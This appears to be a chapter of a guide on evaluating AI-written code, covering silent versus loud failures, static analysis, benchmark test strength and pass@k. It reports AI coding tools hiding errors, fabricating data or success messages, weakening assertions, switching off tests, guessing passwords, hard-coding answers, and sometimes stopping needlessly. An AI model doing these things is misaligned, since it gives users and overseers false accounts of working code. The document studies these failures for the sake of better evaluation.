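The table shows the full split for three models. The PROBE figures are shares of test executions, rounded to whole percentages. The last row gives shares of programs instead. It comes from *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 301 programs for industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machinery.

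| | Right | Wrong output | Timeout | Runtime error | Not compiled or not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Python | 70% | 23% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C++ | 68% | 25% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Java | 69% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, C | 65% | 25% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Rust | 67% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Rust | 25% | 24% | 7% | 13% | 31% |
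| GPT-5.5, controller programs | 84.4% | 12.3% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, wrong outputs were roughly seven or more times as common as runtime errors in every language. From the easiest to the hardest group of problems, its runtime errors rose from 1% to 4% of executions, and its wrong outputs rose from 14% to 42%. Most of its answers to the hardest problems were wrong, but someone tracking only its crash rate would have seen little sign of this.

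GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, produced 254 correct controller programs and 37 that gave wrong outputs. Another 10 attempts produced no program or one that did not compile. None of the 291 compiled programs stopped with a runtime error, so by the rule of three the runtime error rate is below about 1% for tasks of this kind, provided that the tasks are independent. About one in eight of these programs still gave wrong outputs. The platform may partly explain the absence of crashes, since the programs are short and the test system translates them into C, where many faults raise no signal.

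Controllers also complicate the rule of one outcome per run, because they run in a continuous loop. In each cycle, a controller reads its inputs and updates its outputs, and Chen and colleagues compared the outputs after every cycle. In one task, a program had to shift four stored bits by one place. GPT-4o's version overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four. A later reset cleared the bits, and the outputs were correct by the end of the run. Five models together produced 157 programs with wrong outputs, and checking only after the last cycle would have missed 98 of them.

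Runtime errors are common in some evaluations. Across the twelve models in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, about 27% of test executions on NP-complete problems ended in runtime errors, compared with 9% on the easier problems. Some of those models are very small, and the count includes Python's syntax errors. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a study of open models, compile errors were the most common failure for every model, but the stronger models had relatively more crashes or wrong answers. This is expected, because a program has to compile before it can crash or give a wrong answer.

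### How an analyser can cover every input

Testing can push the upper bound on the failure rate down, but seldom to zero. A proof can cover every permitted input without running the program. Interval analysis is one of the simplest methods and can be worked through by hand. Instead of a single value, the analyser gives each variable a range that contains every value the variable could have. Take this program, in which *x* is a whole number from 0 to 10:

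```
y = x + 2
return 100 / y
```

The analyser starts with *x* in [0, 10]. It adds 2 to both ends, which gives *y* in [2, 12]. That range does not contain 0, so the division cannot fail for any permitted *x*. Eleven tests, one for each value of *x*, would have shown the same, but the analyser would still need only these two steps if *x* could be any of a billion numbers.

The conclusion is safe because every rule produces a range that includes all possible results, even if it also includes some impossible ones. For subtraction, the rule is [*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*], which runs from the smallest possible difference to the largest. If the ranges contain all possible values before a step, they also contain all possible values after it, and therefore at the end of the program. An analyser with this property is sound, which means it never classifies an operation as safe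 if it could fail.

The wide ranges are also the source of false alarms. Let *a* and *b* both be whole numbers from 0 to 10:

```
if a > b:
    return 100 / (a - b)
```

Inside the condition, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 9. The subtraction rule gives [1 − 9, 10 − 0], or [−8, 10]. This range contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm because *a* − *b* is always at least 1 at this point. The analyser keeps a range for each variable but does not record that *a* is larger than *b*. The programmer can avoid the warning by storing the difference in a variable *d* and testing whether *d* > 0, which gives *d* the range [1, 10]. A more powerful analyser would record the relation between *a* and *b*, but it would need more computation.

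Other alarms are genuine. A Java program in Nogueira and colleagues' collection filled in an array step by step and, at position *i*, looked up the entry at *i* − 2. Since *i* started at 1, the range of *i* − 2 started at −1, which is not a valid array index. An interval analyser would flag the line without any information about the program's purpose.

Loops need another technique because a range can grow with every pass. If *i* starts at 1 and increases by one each time, its range goes from [1, 1] to [1, 2] to [1, 3], and following this to the end could take as long as running the program. When the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. It then uses the loop's condition, such as *i* ≤ *n*, to bring the range back to [1, *n*]. Widening ensures that the analysis finishes, but it often makes the ranges wider than they need to be. Since no method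 can decide every program correctly, an analyser that is sound and always finishes has to raise some false alarms.

### What SPARK's Silver level promises

SPARK is a restricted version of the programming language Ada, designed so that its tools can prove properties of a program. The prover works with logical formulas rather than ranges alone, so it can use a fact such as *a* > *b*. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* describes five levels, each including the ones before it.

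| Level | What it establishes | Where AdaCore recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | the code keeps to the SPARK language rules | as a step on the way to a higher level |
| Bronze | the program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and uses shared data only as intended | as much of the code as possible |
| Silver | absence of runtime errors (AoRTE) | the default for critical software |
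| Gold | selected key properties, for example that the system moves between its states only in permitted ways | parts with specific safety or security requirements |
| Platinum | the code meets its full functional requirements | only the most critical parts |

At Silver, the prover has shown that no permitted input can make the code divide by zero, overflow a number, read outside an array or raise any other unexpected exception. Functions cannot loop forever either. Because the language's runtime checks are proven never to fail, a project can switch them off to make the program faster.

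Silver's guarantee excludes Storage_Error, the exception that Ada raises when a program runs out of memory. The guarantee is therefore incomplete if running out of memory counts as a runtime error. In the PROBE programs written in C, running out of memory accounted for almost a third of the runtime errors.

Silver also covers only the code that the prover has analysed. Programmers can exclude parts of a program, and they can dismiss a warning if they give a reason, such as that the system always restarts before a counter can overflow. Ariane 5's engineers used similar reasoning to justify leaving three variables unprotected. If code outside the analysed part passes a forbidden value to a proved function and the project has switched off runtime checks, the program may not signal the error. An evaluator of a Silver program should therefore ask which parts the proof covers and which warnings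 programmers dismissed.

Silver also does not guarantee correct results. Version C of the mean function, which divides the sum by the length plus one, could pass. Suppose the list holds at most 1,000 whole numbers, each between minus one million and one million. The programmer states that after *k* numbers the running sum lies between −*k* million and *k* million, and the prover can confirm this for each pass through the loop. The sum therefore stays between minus one billion and one billion, which fits into 32 bits. The divisor lies between 1 and 1,001, so it is never zero, and every check succeeds, even for the empty list.

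Version A, the correct function, can be proved free of runtime errors only with the added condition that the list is not empty, so the proof is slightly harder than for the wrong function. The prover could detect the wrong function's fault only if the programmer also specified that the result must equal the sum divided by the length, which is a correctness requirement.

### A panic in a memory-safe language

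Code written in a memory-safe language can still crash, although vendors sometimes cite the use of one as evidence that it will not. Rust's ordinary rules prevent a program from using memory it has released or reading beyond the end of an array. But they prevent the out-of-bounds read by stopping the program with a panic, which is itself a runtime error.

Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of many large websites, had such a panic on 18 November 2025. Its own account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database access permissions. After the change, a query that helped build a configuration file returned duplicate rows, and the file grew. The file listed the features, or measured properties, that Cloudflare uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The program that loaded the file had reserved memory for 200 features, far more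 than the 60 or so normally in use.

When a file with more than 200 features arrived, the loading code correctly returned an error value. The next piece of code called `unwrap`, a Rust function that takes the result out of a return value and panics if that value is an error, so the program panicked. Visitors to many websites saw error pages from 11:20 UTC, and traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30.

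No memory fault occurred, and the compiler accepted the code because `unwrap` is legal Rust. A prover that checks for possible panics would have flagged the call, because nothing in the program guaranteed that an external file would stay within the limit. The programmers would then have had to decide how the program should handle a file that exceeded it.

The same faulty file produced no error pages for customers still on an older version of Cloudflare's software. That version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots blocked many real people.

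## Finding wrong results hidden by suppressed errors

Code that meets an error can pass it on or replace it with an ordinary value, as Cloudflare's older software did with its bot score of zero. After a replacement, the run no longer counts as a runtime error, but the result is still wrong. Every run ends in a right result, a visible failure or a silent failure, so if the number of right results stays the same, each suppressed crash adds a silent failure.

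### Four ways to hide an error

Suppose a shop uses this Python function to work out the mean price of its products:

```
def mean_price(rows):
    total = 0
    for row in rows:
        price = row["price"]
        if price < 0:
            raise ValueError("negative price")
        total += price
    return total / len(rows)
```

The function raises an error if a product has no price or a negative one. The negative prices come from a supplier who enters −1 for "unknown". A user pastes one of these error messages into a coding tool and asks for a fix. Each of the following changes can make a message go away:

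```
# 1. Catch-all handler: any error becomes 0
try:
    return mean_price(rows)
except Exception:
    return 0

# 2. Invented default: a missing price counts as 0
price = row.get("price", 0)

# 3. Removed check: delete the two lines that reject negative prices

# 4. Fabricated output: made-up rows replace the real ones
if any("price" not in row for row in rows):
    rows = [{"price": 12.50}, {"price": 17.00}]
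```

The table shows the results for three products, of which the first two cost 10 and 20.

| | Third product has no price | Third price is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | error | error |
| 1. Catch-all handler | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Invented default | 10 | error |
| 3. Removed check | error | 9.67 |
| 4. Fabricated output | 14.75 | error |

A mean price of 0 looks odd enough that somebody may investigate, but 14.75 is close to the mean of the two known prices, so nobody has a reason to question it.

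The catch-all handler also hides mistakes in the code itself. If the programmer had misspelled `total`, the function would return 0 for every list. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the query fails. The calling code receives 0 whether the stored number is 0 or the connection was lost. If the query names the wrong table, testers may not notice until users are affected.

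Sometimes the fabricated output is a success message. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, Morabito and Wu (2025) used GPT-4o and several open models to prepare machine-learning software for small devices. Some of the generated scripts processed a dataset and reported success but never saved the result. The error appeared only when the next program could not find the file. Another program compiled and read a colour sensor but never ran the trained model it was supposed to use.

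### When a fallback is correct

Handling an error inside the program is often right. A currency converter may use yesterday's exchange rates when the bank's server does not respond, if its specification allows this and the page shows the date of the rates. An evaluator can check whether the specification names the condition and the substitute value, and whether the caller or the user can tell that the program used the substitute. For `mean_price`, an acceptable fallback might return 15 with a note that one of the three products has no price.

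Logging an error may not be enough. The database function in the LessWrong post logs a warning, but its caller receives only the 0. Version B of the mean function is harder to judge, because specification 2 requires it to return 0 for an empty list. The evaluator should count version B as correct and question the specification.

Even a well-reported fallback may be the wrong repair. *The Coming Loop* (2026), a programmer's essay, argues that models tend to add a local defence for each local failure, when the better fix is to make the malformed data impossible. The shop's program could reject products without a valid price when it loads the file, so later functions would not need error handlers for them.

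### How common such handlers are

Exception swallowing means catching an exception and carrying on without reporting it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of a related pattern, broad exception handling. The study covered 302,579 commits (saved changes to a project) from 6,299 public repositories, each carrying the mark of one of five AI coding assistants. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit and attributed a new warning to the AI if it concerned a line that the commit had changed. Broad exception handling was the most frequent type among the 484,366 new issues, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all issues in Python code. In one case, Claude Code put the code that loaded a data file inside `try` and followed it with `except: pass`, which ignores every possible error, and the developers repaired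 it within hours.

These figures do not measure how many results were wrong. A broad handler may report the error properly, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of issues of all kinds, about 14% were false alarms. The study also has no comparison with human programmers. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817), the category that includes broad handlers, than they added (432,748).

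Tests seldom run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests never ran 81.0% of the lines that coding agents added in Python error-handling blocks. In Java the figure was 86.0%, compared with 13.3% for `if` statements, though the 86.0% comes from only 43 lines. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs are mortally terrified of exceptions*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that such handlers fill the code with paths nobody has ever exercised. The code that supplies a fallback value may therefore run for the first time when a customer's data is damaged.

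### Twiss's missing column

In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026), Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models, argued that newer AI models increasingly produce silent failures. His test was a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table has no such column, so Python stops with an error naming the missing column, and no change to the code can supply the missing data. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT and asked them to fix it and return only the completed code.

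Twiss ran ten trials per model. He graded an answer as helpful if it suggested that the column was probably missing, useless if it did little more than restate the question, and counterproductive if, for example, it made up data to avoid the error. He rated all ten of GPT-4's answers helpful. Three ignored the instruction and explained that the column was probably missing, six added code that would report the problem, and one repeated the original program, which would count as useless on his own scale. In nine of ten trials, GPT-4.1 printed the table's actual columns and added a comment suggesting that he check them. GPT-5 used the row number plus 1 every time, so the program ran but filled the new column with numbers unrelated to the missing data. Twiss reported a similar trend for Anthropic's Claude models.

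The test shows the mechanism clearly, but it is too limited to support the article's title. Ten answers to one request show only how consistently a model handles that request, and the same person designed the task and graded the answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The column's name also matters because in pandas, the library the program used, the row labels are called the "index". GPT-5 may have plausibly interpreted the request as referring to those labels. It could still have stated that interpretation in a code comment, which is where GPT-4.1 put its advice.

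The article drew about 500 comments on Hacker News. Several objected that the prompt, by forbidding commentary, ruled out the answer Twiss considered best, and that GPT-4 got some of its credit for answers that broke this instruction. One commenter said that GPT-5 had been trained to follow instructions more strictly, so it would do worse on such a test. Others had seen similar behaviour. One had asked GPT-5.2 to find out why an assertion (a built-in check) failed, and the model replaced the assertion with one that no longer checked the same thing.

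*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) provides some evidence that a prompt's wording can matter this much. It asked models to predict what short programs would output. For programs that raise an exception, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 15% with a prompt that did not mention exceptions, and rose to about 81% with an added instruction and an example. Predicting an error is a different task from repairing one, but the result suggests that Twiss should have repeated his test with a prompt that allowed the model to report a problem.

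A larger comparison of older and newer models gives his claim some support. According to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the code-analysis company Sonar found that a newer model passed more Java tests than its predecessor, but its bugs were more severe. A severe bug may raise an error or fail silently, so this finding does not show whether silent failures are increasing.

### Does training reward hidden errors?

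Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions". He suspected the cause was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many programs and a scoring rule rewards some of them, but said he did not know what the labs do at this stage. The LessWrong post states the same explanation as fact, without data. It argues that if the rule penalises crashes and failed tests, a model learns to write code that avoids both, and a catch-all handler is an easy way to do that.

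At least one published scoring rule gives a wrong result a higher score than a crash. *RLPF* (2026), a method for training models to write fast programs, gives −0.05 if the answer contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it fails to run successfully and 0.10 if it runs but its output is wrong. The paper's stated reason is that most programs fail early in training, and a model cannot learn if it always receives the same score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) likewise gives partial credit for valid syntax and stable running before requiring a correct result.

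How much this matters depends on the other attempts at the same task. GRPO, a common training method that *RLPF* discusses, scores several attempts and makes those above the group's average more likely. If two of four attempts crash and two give wrong output, the average is 0.075, so training makes the wrong outputs more likely. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so the small gap between them does not weaken this effect. If instead one attempt is correct and scores 1, one gives wrong output and two crash, the average is 0.30, and training discourages both the wrong output and the crashes. Training therefore encourages wrong results mainly on tasks that the model cannot yet solve. These include every impossible task, where an answer that says the task is impossible and gives no code would score −0.05, the lowest score of all.

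A scoring rule that gives no credit for either a crash or a wrong result doesn't by itself favor hiding errors. It rewards a hidden error only if the value returned in place of the error passes the tests, which may happen when the tests are weak.

*X-Coder* (2026) reports a review of 700 programs from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty used tricks, mostly hard-coded answers to the sample inputs, and 59 of those failed every hidden test. Tricks can evidently appear even where they earn no reward, though the hidden tests measured the finished model, not the rewards it had received in training.

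Twiss proposed a different cause. He suspected that companies train on whether users accept the code, and that inexperienced users accept anything that runs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues confirm in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer partly on how users respond to it. They also report that the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after discovering each behaviour.

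Both tricks produce a visible non-answer, the opposite of what Twiss observed. A flawed reward can therefore push a model towards silent failure or excessive caution, depending on the reward's details. The commercial labs' scoring rules are mostly secret, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with partial credit for code that runs and one without, and compare how often they fail silently on tasks that neither can solve.

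### Invented functions and packages

Models sometimes call functions that do not exist. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), Willison argues that these calls matter less than other mistakes, because running the code produces an error immediately and an agent can usually correct it. He thinks the real risk is mistakes that the compiler or interpreter does not catch, and advises users to run the program and check what it does.

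His argument assumes that someone sees the error. If code calls an invented function inside a try block with a catch-all handler, Python raises the error, but the handler discards it. The program continues with the fallback value, and the invented function becomes a silent failure like any other.

Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that does not exist, and 16 explained how to use it. If an attacker had registered the name, the package would have installed without an error.

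That request was one of 270 that no program could satisfy. Some named packages that don't exist, and others asked for the mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. The models answered 54% of these requests with code that had no basis in fact and refused 31%. Of the baseless answers, 43% would compile and run and were wrong only in what their comments or explanations claimed. Running the code, as Willison recommends, exposes these errors only if the user also checks those claims.

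Larger models gave fewer baseless answers, especially on theoretically impossible algorithms, where the share fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On fictional packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question also raised the rate of baseless answers by 21 percentage points.

### Tasks that should end in a report

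Every task in an ordinary benchmark has a solution, so a tool can't earn credit for reporting that a task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes tasks impossible by changing a test so that it contradicts the written description. In one task, a function has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often a tool cheats.

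In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead damaged the agents' environment. They took 102 repair tasks from Python projects and introduced up to twelve faults into each, such as a source folder the agent could not change or a missing library it could not install. Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps. When only outside help could solve the problem, the agents had seen enough evidence to recognize this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. About a third still continued until they ran out of steps, though they could have ended the run and marked the result as unverified.

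An agent that runs out of steps fails visibly. But in 3.9% of the runs, an agent tried something the researchers classed as unsafe after it had seen the evidence, such as guessing a password, switching off a test or making the tests run a substitute for the code they were meant to check. The last two can produce a false report of success. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Unsafe attempts fell to 0.7% of runs, and the share of runs that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. An evaluator should therefore record whether the AI coding tool under test had a way to report a problem.

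The reporting tool sometimes led agents to stop when they could have continued. Some of the faults disappeared after two failed attempts, but in ten runs the agent asked for help without repairing anything. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A tool that always refuses would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of impossible tasks. To guard against this, Dasu and colleagues included 91 solvable requests, each only slightly different from an impossible one.

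### Counting loud and silent failures together

An evaluator can combine these methods. Most tasks should have valid data and a known result. Others should have damaged data, such as a deleted column, text in place of a number, a truncated file or a date in the wrong format. A few should contain a fault that disappears on retry or a missing value that has a default in the specification, so that a tool loses points if it reports every irregularity. The evaluator writes down the required response to each task before running any of them.

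An evaluator can introduce damaged data at two stages. Giving it to the tool while it writes the program, as in Twiss's test, shows whether the tool reports the problem. Giving the tool only valid data, then running the finished program on a damaged file, shows whether the program reports it. A tool may do well at one stage and badly at the other, so the evaluator should keep the results separate.

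Each outcome then falls into one of three classes.

| What happened | Valid data, result required | Damaged data, report required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | right | not possible |
| Ordinary-looking but wrong or invented result | silent failure | silent failure |
| Report or error that names the actual problem | does not arise | right |
| Crash, timeout, refusal or unrelated error | loud failure | loud failure |

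Recent versions of Python can also record every exception, including those that a handler catches. If a handler caught an exception and the program then finished normally, the run is worth inspecting, though many such runs will be harmless. This method misses invented defaults such as `row.get("price", 0)`, which raise no exception. Only comparing the program's response with the required one will reveal those.

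Consider two imaginary tools, A and B, on 100 tasks, 70 with valid data and 30 with damaged data that the program must report.

| | Right | Loud failure | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, 70 valid tasks | 58 | 9 | 3 |
| Tool A, 30 damaged tasks | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| **Tool A, total** | **80** | **13** | **7** |
| Tool B, 70 valid tasks | 61 | 2 | 7 |
| Tool B, 30 damaged tasks | 9 | 1 | 20 |
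| **Tool B, total** | **70** | **3** | **27** |

An evaluator who used only the valid tasks would probably choose tool B, which crashed less often and got three more tasks right, though that three-task difference could easily be chance. On all 100 tasks, B still has far fewer loud failures but almost four times as many silent ones. Of the results that looked ordinary, 7 of tool A's 65 (11%) were wrong, compared with 27 of tool B's 88 (31%). A user could not have told which of B's results were wrong.

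The totals depend on the share of damaged tasks, which is deliberately high here. If only 2% of the files in real use are damaged, the evaluator can weight the two groups to match. Tool A then has 12.9% loud and 4.5% silent failures, and tool B has 2.9% loud and 11.1% silent ones. B now gives more right results overall, 86.0% against 82.7%, but it has 6.7 percentage points more silent failures and 10 points fewer loud ones. A is therefore the better choice if a silent failure does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a loud one.

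## Measuring correctness with tests

The comparison of tools A and B relied on someone knowing the right result for each of the 100 tasks. A person can work out that many results by hand, but published evaluations cover thousands of programs, so they use automated tests. A program that passes the tests may still fail on an untested input, and a correct program may fail a test that checks for something the task didn't specify. The more often these errors occur, the less reliable the score is.

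### From tests to a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a short description, and must write the rest. The evaluator runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. An older method measured how closely a program's text resembled a reference solution. The researchers rejected it because many different programs do the same job, and wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones.

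SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that resolves the report. A developer has already resolved each one, and that developer's change is the reference patch. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the benchmark runs two groups of tests on the model's patch. Tests in the first group failed before the developer's change and should now pass. Tests in the second group passed before the change and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. A patch has to pass both groups, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

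The model does not see the benchmark's tests, because an agent that can see a test may pass it without solving the task. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an experiment in which agents could see model-written tests but not the benchmark's own. Of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the visible tests, 21.8% failed the benchmark's tests. After the agent revised its patches against the visible tests, more patches passed them, but 25.5% of those passing patches failed the benchmark's tests.

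Some errors come from how a benchmark runs its tests. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developer changed. PatchDiff, an audit that Wu and colleagues review, ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed the benchmark, and 68 failed. Another audit, UTBoost, corrected faults in the program that reads the test logs, which changed the verdict on 79 patches.

### One attempt or the best of several

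Language models can give a different answer every time, so evaluators often collect several attempts per problem. Suppose that *c* of *n* attempts pass. Evaluators use the name pass@*k* for the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one that passes:

> pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(*n*, *k*) possible selections, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With ten attempts, of which three pass:

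> pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
>
> pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

The benchmark's score is the average over all problems. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of using the pass rate of 0.30 to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83 is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

The 0.92 is the chance that at least one of the five programs is right. A user who cannot tell which one is right and picks at random still has only a 0.30 chance of getting a right one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@*k* as the best of *k* attempts, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. In their results, Codex-S, an early coding model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 77.5% with 100. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, which is only about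 a sixth of the gain.

For coding agents, Brand and Denain recommend reporting the single-attempt score, which they consider closer to what users experience. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this for DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI's chart shows pass@1 averaged over four runs, and its data includes pass@4 separately.

### Correcting a score for wrong verdicts

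False passes and false fails both distort a score, but an evaluator who knows how common they are can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of right programs that the tests accept and *f* the share of wrong programs that they accept. Let *c* now stand for the true share of right programs, which the evaluator wants to know. The observed pass rate *P* consists of right programs that pass and wrong programs that pass:

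> *P* = *c* · *s* + (1 − *c*) · *f*
>
> *P* − *f* = *c* · (*s* − *f*)
>
> *c* = (*P* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *P* = 0.80, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30, the formula gives *c* = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. Of 100 programs, about 77 are correct, and 73 of those pass. Of the 23 wrong programs, 7 pass, for a total of 80 passes. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

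The table shows the true share of right programs for several pass rates, with *s* fixed at 0.95.

| Observed pass rate | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.30 | *f* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | impossible |

With strict tests, a good tool can be slightly better than its score, because its false fails outnumber its false passes. Weak tests overstate the correctness of poor tools most, since poor tools produce more wrong programs that might pass. With *f* = 0.30, a tool with a 40% pass rate writes a correct program only 15% of the time. The formula gives a negative number in the cell marked "impossible", so the assumed *f* or *s* does not fit these programs.

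To estimate *f* and *s*, the evaluator can run the tests on programs known to be wrong or right. A precise estimate takes many programs. If the tests accept 6 of 20 wrong programs, the estimate of *f* is 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.54. In the example, the true share of right programs could therefore be from 63% to 82%, even if *s* is known exactly. The wrong programs also have to contain the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, because crude faults are easier to catch than subtle ones.

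An audit of passing programs measures the share of them that are wrong, which is not the same as *f*. In the example, 7 of the 80 passing programs are wrong, or about 9%, although *f* is 30%. It is not always clear what a published error rate is a share of. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a check by Datacurve on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. According to a language model used as a judge, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these figures are *f* and 1 − *s*, a score of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 61%. If they are shares of all attempts, the true rate is about 66%.

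False passes can also inflate scores more when a model gets repeated attempts. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one in ten of its wrong programs passes the tests. Its pass@1 is 0.10, and its pass@10 is about 0.65.

### Checks that need no expected value

More tests usually lower *f*, but someone has to supply the expected output for each one. Three methods avoid most of this work and can check thousands of generated inputs. The mean function shows how they differ. As before, version A divides the sum by the length, and version C divides it by the length plus one.

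In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for every permitted input, and a tool such as the Python library Hypothesis searches for an input that violates it. For example, the mean of a non-empty list must lie between its smallest and largest numbers. Version C passes on [2, 4], where it returns 2, but fails on [1], where it returns 0.5. A single property is seldom enough. A function that returns the first number in the list would always satisfy this one. A property can also be too strict. For the list [0.1, 0.1, 0.1], ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 as 0.10000000000000002, slightly above the largest number, so the test must allow for rounding or version A will fail.

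Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. For [2, 4], `statistics.mean` from Python's standard library returns 3, while version C returns 2. A difference does not show which program is wrong, or whether either is. For the empty list, `statistics.mean` raises an error and version B returns 0, which is correct under specification 2 and wrong under specification 3. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness if the same model wrote both programs from the same misreading of the task.

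Metamorphic testing compares runs of a single program on related inputs, as in the earlier example of adding 10 to each number. Repeating the whole list should leave the mean unchanged, but version C returns 2 for [2, 4] and 2.4 for [2, 4, 2, 4]. Doubling every number should double the mean, and version C passes that test. Each relation catches only some errors. A function that mistakenly returns the median, or middle value, passes all three tests. Raising only the largest number can expose it. Changing [1, 2, 6] to [1, 2, 9] should raise the mean from 3 to 4, but the median stays at 2.

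### How SWE-ABS strengthens tests

EvalPlus (2023) was an early effort to strengthen the tests in existing coding benchmarks. According to Wu and colleagues, it used a language model to write new test inputs, altered those to produce more, and discarded any that broke the task's conditions. A reference program supplied the expected outputs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that the resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 764 additional tests per problem. The added tests exposed wrong programs that HumanEval had accepted.

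In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (March 2026) applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified. They worked in two stages because changes to whole projects are harder to test than single functions, and they used GPT-5 to write the tests.

The first stage looks for code that the existing tests do not run:

1. GPT-5 receives the bug report, the reference patch and its tests, and writes additional tests for unusual cases.
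2. It reviews these tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The reference patch must still pass.
3. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. GPT-5 writes tests for those lines that no test has run yet.

A test can run a line without detecting a wrong result, so the second stage checks the tests for weaknesses. A model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three models then vote on whether each patch is relevant to the bug report and whether it behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a new test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. If a patch that behaves correctly fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

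One task, from the astronomy library Astropy, involved a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The program had to accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The deliberately wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests contained only the first two spellings.

Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it from first place to fifth, and the second-place agent took first. All the submissions were made before the end of 2025, so the results do not cover current tools.

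Most of the drop in the agents' scores came from the simplest step, GPT-5's first tests, which alone lowered them by an average of 10.34 percentage points. Adding the search for unexecuted lines increased the average drop only to 11.30 points, while adding the deliberately wrong patches increased it to 14.56. The whole procedure cost about $2.50 per task.

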